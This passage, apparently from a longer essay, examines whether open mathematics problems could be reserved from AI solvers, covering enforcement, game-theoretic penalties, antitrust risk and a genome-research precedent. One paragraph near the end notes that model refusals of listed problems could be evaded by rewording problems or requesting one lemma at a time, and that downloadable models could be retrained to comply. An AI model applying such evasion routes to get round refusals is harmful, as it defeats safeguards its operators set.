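Limits also delay knowledge, which can do harm. If ETH had been on a five-year off-limits list, researchers would have gone on deriving results from a hypothesis that has since been refuted, and students would have written theses on those results. For other problems, a delay would do very little harm. *Mathematicians need to act* accepts that mathematics would progress more slowly without AI, but argues that nobody is obliged to pursue it as fast as possible, since most pure mathematics doesn't directly affect people outside the field. Both arguments can be right about different problems, but one has to know before a problem is solved whether delaying its solution would do harm.

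A broad ban would also most affect the people with the fewest alternatives. An amateur, or a lecturer at a college without a research group, may have only a chatbot to ask about a difficult lemma, while a professor at a rich university can ask a colleague. Attempting all ten lemmas in First Proof's third batch with Astra cost $36. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems and invites anyone to connect an AI agent to one of them. It accepts any answer that passes a proof checker, regardless of who submitted it. The site could open research to everybody, but it could also use up problems that students might have chosen as thesis topics. A rule that put problems off limits to all automated solvers would stop the site's users as well as OpenAI. AGMAI's request would not affect those users, because it applies only to companies with private models, and it might even help them by removing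 their strongest competitors.

Another issue is who has the right to reserve a question. Mathematicians publish conjectures partly so that others will try them, and they have never owned the problems they work on. The student at Caltech illustrates the difficulty with two cases. In one, mathematicians A and B both try to prove a statement and B finishes first. In the other, B asks a language model for the proof, checks it and publishes before A is done. The student objects only to the second case, but is unsure whether any coherent moral theory separates the two.

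The two cases differ in their effects. When B has to do the work, A has a fair chance and B learns something. If a model can do it in an afternoon, nobody can safely spend a year on the statement once others know it is promising. This supports the old courtesy of not rushing to finish a problem that a doctoral student is known to be working on. It gives much weaker support for reserving a conjecture that has been public for 80 years and that thousands of people want settled.

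## Why an off-limits list is hard to enforce

OpenAI openly declined AGMAI's request and said it would keep testing its internal models on mathematics. Enforcing an off-limits list would also mean dealing with people who publicly accept the list but secretly break it, and with many others who never agreed to it. Nobody has yet tried to enforce such a list, so the evidence about how one would work comes from what people have already done with automated solvers.

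### Private attempts

A company runs its solver on its own computers, where a search for a proof of a listed conjecture looks much like any other job. Nobody outside hears about a failed search, and the company decides when to publish a successful one and how to describe what it did. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes how OpenAI's model went on producing proofs privately while mathematicians were still arguing about Navier–Stokes. By the time the company chose to tell them, the model had resolved more than 100 problems.

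Failures are even harder to count. After OpenAI presented ten results in August, the mathematician Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026) in *OpenAI, updated*, passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get them. He added that he did not know how much of an insider his source was. If the figure is right, about 490 attempts left no public trace.

Individuals' attempts are just as hard to see. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects short comments from the days after OpenAI's October release. In one, the group theorist Xiaolei Wu mentions that he had often used ChatGPT to try to settle one of the problems in the release, a question about an infinite group called Thompson's group F. Other people know about those attempts only because he mentioned them.

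An attempt does limited harm as long as its result stays private. People can still learn as much from working on the problem, and other companies can still use it as a test. The problem loses research value when a solution is published, or when rumours of one spread, as they did in September. A rule against publishing solutions would be much easier to police than a rule against looking for them. But it would contradict AGMAI's advice to release significant results as soon as possible, and a student might spend four years on a question that a company had already solved privately.

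Enforcing an off-limits list by inspection would require someone outside the company to read the prompts and outputs of its unreleased models, which are among its most valuable secrets. The inspector would also have to recognise listed problems stated in unfamiliar terms, which a search for matching words would miss.

### Anyone with a subscription

Even if the large companies allowed inspections, many other people could break the rule. Dave Anderson of Ohio State University showed how little effort this takes. He used a list of open problems in algebraic combinatorics that grew out of a 2022 conference at the University of Minnesota. He asked Claude which three problems looked most suitable for an AI system to attempt by itself, then ran Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on three problems from the list (OPAC-008, OPAC-009 and OPAC-012).

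Anderson gave the models a folder with the problem in it, asked for a proof or a counterexample, and told them to write up any important results. After that he mostly typed variations on "Keep going!" None of his messages contained mathematics. The models struggled with OPAC-008, although they claimed some progress. They produced what they presented as solutions to the other two problems within a couple of hours.

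Anderson puts "solved" in quotation marks because he had neither checked the solutions carefully nor verified them in Lean. He says that if a journal editor had once asked him for a quick opinion on these papers, he might well have said they were worth refereeing. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often public models succeed, especially if a model had picked the problems as the most promising. It is good evidence of the effort involved, which Anderson compares to setting up the web pages where he posted the results. A wrong solution can also do damage, since an expert has to spend time finding the error and a student may drop the problem in the meantime.

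The more groups that can attack a listed problem, the less likely it is that all of them will abstain. As a rough illustration, if 50 groups are capable of attacking a problem and each independently abstains with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them abstain is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. A group that breaks the rule may still fail to solve the problem, so the last column below is based on a 20% success rate for each such group.

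| Chance that each group abstains | Chance that all 50 abstain | Chance that nobody solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 61% |
| 99% | 61% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 99% |

The groups would probably influence each other. If all 50 followed the same leader, the 8% in the top row could rise to 95%, so a strong shared norm would help a great deal. But 50 is a low number for problems like Anderson's, which anyone with a subscription can try. If the figures in the top row applied afresh in each year of a five-year ban, the problem would have only an 8% chance of still being unsolved at the end.

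Mathematicians do not currently share such a norm. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of the University of Oxford argues for preserving people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not for preserving unsolved problems merely to protect a familiar way of working. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wants mathematicians and computer scientists to press AI companies to behave better, but he points out that the members of the Association for Human Mathematics speak for themselves, not for the whole field. Someone who agrees with Juhász might attempt a listed problem and see nothing wrong with doing so.

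### Problems that fall together

People can also settle a listed problem without working on it, because a result on another problem can imply the answer. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also refuted the stronger version, and OpenAI's October release contains longer chains of dependent results. One of its papers is about Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, the question of whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release, one of them about elliptic curves.

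If a list had included only Hilbert's problem, a solver could have proved both supporting results without breaking any rule. The listing would still have left the 62 pages for people to work out themselves, but it would not have protected the supporting results, which the owner of another solver could have combined. Another paper in the release proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues count four other papers in the release that cite it.

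Methods tend to be useful in more subjects than theorems are. In the same collection of reactions, Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick that replaces a smooth space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He found the trick, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". If one problem's subject had been banned, a solver could still have developed the method in the other subject.

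Careful selection removes only the connections experts already know about. When Bloom chose the 68 conjectures for FrontierMath Erdős, he tried to make them independent, so that solving one would not immediately settle another. Seven of them nevertheless concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 5, 7, in which no two pairs have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom write that a single new insight might answer all seven, although this would surprise them.

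### A list of targets

A public list of problems draws people to those problems, whatever the list is for. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 of the Erdős problems on Bloom's website changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, some because people had found or verified older solutions. Bloom had hoped that modern methods would clear up the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones that would show the limits of present knowledge. But the list also drew people with AI systems. *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a website that documents language models' attempts at open problems, takes some of its problems from Bloom's list and others from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians.

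Putting famous problems on an off-limits list would reveal little. Wu writes that almost all the major open problems in his field were in OpenAI's release, and nobody had needed a special list to find them. Leech and colleagues also count 90 problems from a "top 500" that AI systems had ranked. Listing a lesser-known question that a few specialists consider promising is riskier, because it would publish their judgement, which is the valuable part. Such questions often suit a doctoral student. Encryption protected First Proof's answers, but it can't protect an off-limits list, because people have to read the list to follow it.

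### A proof stays public

Publishing a proof of an off-limits problem can't be undone, whereas a court can often order someone who breaks a property rule to return what they took. Leech and colleagues report that by 10 October, three of the proofs in OpenAI's release had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs. Withdrawing a faulty proof removes the claim that it is correct, but anyone who has read it can still use its ideas. Withdrawing a correct proof would not even remove that claim. For example, someone outside OpenAI had already repeated the check of the zeta result and posted it on a separate page.

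A counterexample is even harder to take back. Adamczewski and Bloom mention that on 19 July Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample to the three-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, which is about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed. He said he discovered it using Claude Fable 5. A mathematician who has copied the formulas can check them with algebra software even if the original post is deleted.

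A penalty imposed after a breach therefore can't restore the problem's value for research or for testing later models. It can only discourage future breaches, and only if it is large enough.

### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose two companies can each solve a listed problem. The table below gives the payoff to the company in the left-hand column. The numbers are invented and stand for everything a company cares about, such as publicity, customers and goodwill.

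| | Rival abstains | Rival solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Company abstains | 3 | 0 |
| Company solves the problem | 5 | 1 |

If its rival abstains, a company gets 5 by solving the problem and 3 by abstaining. If its rival solves the problem, the company gets 1 by solving it too and 0 by abstaining. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each company does better by solving the problem whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by abstaining.

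Now suppose that a cheat has a probability q of getting caught and then pays a penalty F. Cheating on an abstaining rival brings 5 − qF on average, which is no better than 3 once

qF ≥ 2.

With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty has to be 10, which is twice the value of solving the problem alone. If detection were certain, a penalty of 2 would be enough.

A penalty that is too small may deter one company but not both. If qF is 1.5, a company still does better by cheating when its rival abstains, since 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 is more than 3. It does worse by cheating when its rival also cheats, since 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 is less than 0. One company then has a reason to solve the problem and the other has a reason to stay out, so the penalty would discourage duplicate work without protecting the problem.

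A company has to publish its solution to get publicity for it, but the chance of detection could still be only 20% because outsiders also have to establish that the company broke the rule. The company might say that the proof came out of work on an unlisted problem, that the model found it before the list took effect, or that an employee did it as a personal project. Such explanations can be true. For example, Buckmaster and Alpöge's work on fluids was a personal project, although Alpöge worked for Anthropic.

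Companies that compete over many problems have another reason to hold back. Suppose that one breach ends the cooperation for good, so that both companies get 1 in every later round, and that each values the next round at a fraction d of the present one. Abstaining is worth 3 / (1 − d) in total, and cheating is worth 5 + d / (1 − d). Abstaining is at least as good when d is 0.5 or more, even with no penalty. This result depends on each company noticing when the other has cheated. Cooperation is also harder to sustain for the most famous problems, where a single success may be worth more than all the later rounds.

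### The legal risk of an agreement

In the example, each company wants to abstain only if it can rely on the other to abstain too, so the obvious solution is an agreement. In the United States, competitors who agree to hold back may face an antitrust suit. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the four named plaintiffs want to represent paid subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

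The plaintiffs place most of the alleged coordination on 12 September. That day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. Amodei had foreseen the legal difficulty and asked the US government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

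The suit concerns AI development in general, not mathematics, and so far it consists only of allegations. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs don't object if a company decides on its own to slow down. They object to an agreement that would, in the words of the complaint, "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". By that reasoning, each company could safely adopt an off-limits list by itself, but companies would take a risk by promising each other to keep to it, and in the two-company example only that mutual promise makes restraint worthwhile.

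The companies' legal risk probably depends on what they agree to. If they all made their commercial models refuse certain problems, a subscriber could say that the product had become less useful, which is close to the harm the plaintiffs alleged in September. Under a promise about internal research, subscribers would lose nothing directly. The waiver that Amodei wanted might not help in either case, because protecting thesis topics is not a safety matter. A law or government order would avoid the problem, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for regulation, but Fortune reports that President Trump rejected the calls for it.

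### Measures that could work in part

Journals, prize committees and funders could refuse to reward solutions that break the rule. This would affect students and university researchers, who need publications and grants. It would have much less effect on OpenAI, which published its October papers on its own page and did not intend to claim the Clay prize for Navier–Stokes. A refusal to publish would also give authors a reason to hide that they used a solver, and a referee usually can't tell from a proof how the author found it.

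In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell University, suggests a version that does not depend on catching anyone. Institutions would decide which kinds of mathematical work to encourage, say so clearly, and reward that work with jobs, publications and awards. Hiring committees would change their job advertisements in the current cycle. If a committee gave less weight to the number of problems solved, applicants would gain less by feeding a list to a chatbot and so have less reason to break the rule, though this would not protect any particular problem.

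Companies could also make their commercial models refuse to work on listed problems. Anderson's experiment suggests that this would stop many casual attempts, since he only supplied the published statement and asked for a solution. If refusals raised each group's chance of abstaining from 95% to 99.9%, the chance that all 50 abstained would rise from 8% to 95%. A determined user could get round the refusal by rewording the problem or asking for one lemma at a time. A stricter filter would catch more of these requests, but it would also block students trying to understand the problem and mathematicians working on related ones.

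Even if models refused to work on the listed problems, a company's own researchers could use a version that doesn't refuse, and people who run downloadable models on their own computers could retrain them to comply. The risk from downloadable models may be small for now, since one of them, Kimi K3, solved none of the lemmas in First Proof's third batch, but it will grow as such models improve.

A short reservation would be easier to enforce than a permanent ban. A supervisor might register a narrow question for a student for two years, after which anyone could attempt it by any means. Companies would lose little by waiting. In the two-company example, suppose that a short wait raises the payoff when both abstain from 3 to 4.5. Cheating on an abstaining rival then stops being worthwhile when the expected penalty, qF, reaches 0.5, so a penalty of only 2.5 is enough if the chance of detection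 is 20%. Each company would still have to trust the other to wait, since deterring a company that expects its rival to cheat would take a penalty twice as large. Another weakness, shared by any public list, is that the register would show which questions supervisors think a student can solve.

Disclosing attempts would make a pattern of breaches easier to see, although it would not reserve any problems. OpenAI has met part of AGMAI's request for such disclosure by giving a total of about 4,000 attempted problems, which allows a better estimate of the success rate. According to Leech and colleagues, the company claims complete solutions for 63% of its 372 groups of results and special cases for another 27%. If each group concerns one problem, that is about 234 complete solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. But a mathematician cannot tell from the total whether the model tried a particular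 problem.

A company could go further by publishing a hash of its problem list before a run and the list afterwards. Readers could then confirm that it hadn't left out the problems it failed to solve, but they couldn't rule out an unregistered second run. So far, disclosure has been easier to get from individuals. Anderson posted the full details of his sessions on the two problems he describes as "solved", and *Problem Hunting with LLMs* exists to document attempts.

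### A precedent from genome research

*Open problems, open mathematics* (Auffinger, 2026) describes how biologists changed their rules when they faced a similar conflict between openness and credit. The Bermuda Principles, which date from the Human Genome Project, asked scientists to make their sequence data public quickly. This helped everyone, but it meant that rivals could analyse the data before the scientists who had produced it. The later Fort Lauderdale Agreement tried to keep the data open while giving its producers proper recognition, and it placed responsibilities on data producers, users and funders.

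Under the agreement, which came out of a 2003 meeting, other scientists could use the data immediately but were expected to give the producers the first chance to publish an overall analysis. A similar agreement in mathematics might let a researcher post a problem with a plan for solving it, and others would not use the plan for a fixed time. This would protect the researcher's credit without requiring secrecy.

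Auffinger, of Northwestern University, offers the agreement as a case in which a community changed the status quo, which is a weaker claim than saying that scientists generally obeyed it. He says he doesn't know what the right equivalent for mathematics would be. There is also reason to expect better compliance in genetics, because anyone who publishes an analysis of a genome has to say where the data came from, so a breach is visible in the paper. In mathematics, a solver needs only the statement of a problem, which may be one sentence long, and the finished proof need not show whose plan it followed.

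Funding agencies had influence in genetics because they paid for much of the work on both sides. They have similar influence over university mathematicians, and a grant condition could stop a professor from using a chatbot to solve a problem reserved for a student. But an AI company that can spend several million dollars on one theorem doesn't depend on research grants.

### Keeping problems private

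If rules can't protect a problem, its owner can keep it private, which requires no inspectors or penalties. People can still learn from the problem, and it remains useful as a test because no model has had access to an answer. First Proof depends on researchers who withhold finished lemmas for a few months for this purpose.

Holding back unfinished work does more harm. Auffinger describes how freely mathematicians have shared problems, ideas and even whole proof outlines with people they had just met. Others could point out an obstacle, notice a route the author had missed, or take the question in a new direction. He suspects this openness lasted partly because turning an outline into a proof took so much effort that sharing an outline was fairly safe. A solver that can do the same work in hours removes that protection.

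Keeping promising questions private would hurt students more than professors. A professor with a permanent job can keep a good idea private for years, while a student has to show results before the funding runs out and often needs advice to get them. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff introduce their survey of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), by noting that these people have the most at stake personally. Students also have fewer private contacts, so they would lose more if experts discussed promising questions only with friends.

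Some mathematicians have already begun withholding work. Auffinger wrote on 22 September that in the previous few weeks colleagues had told him they would no longer post on arXiv, the website where mathematicians share papers before peer review. He has also started advising his own students to be extra careful about sharing work in progress. His account can't show how common this is, because he is only one mathematician and doesn't say how many colleagues he means. But he has also seen trainees rush papers online because they fear that somebody else will quickly carry out a strategy outlined in earlier work.
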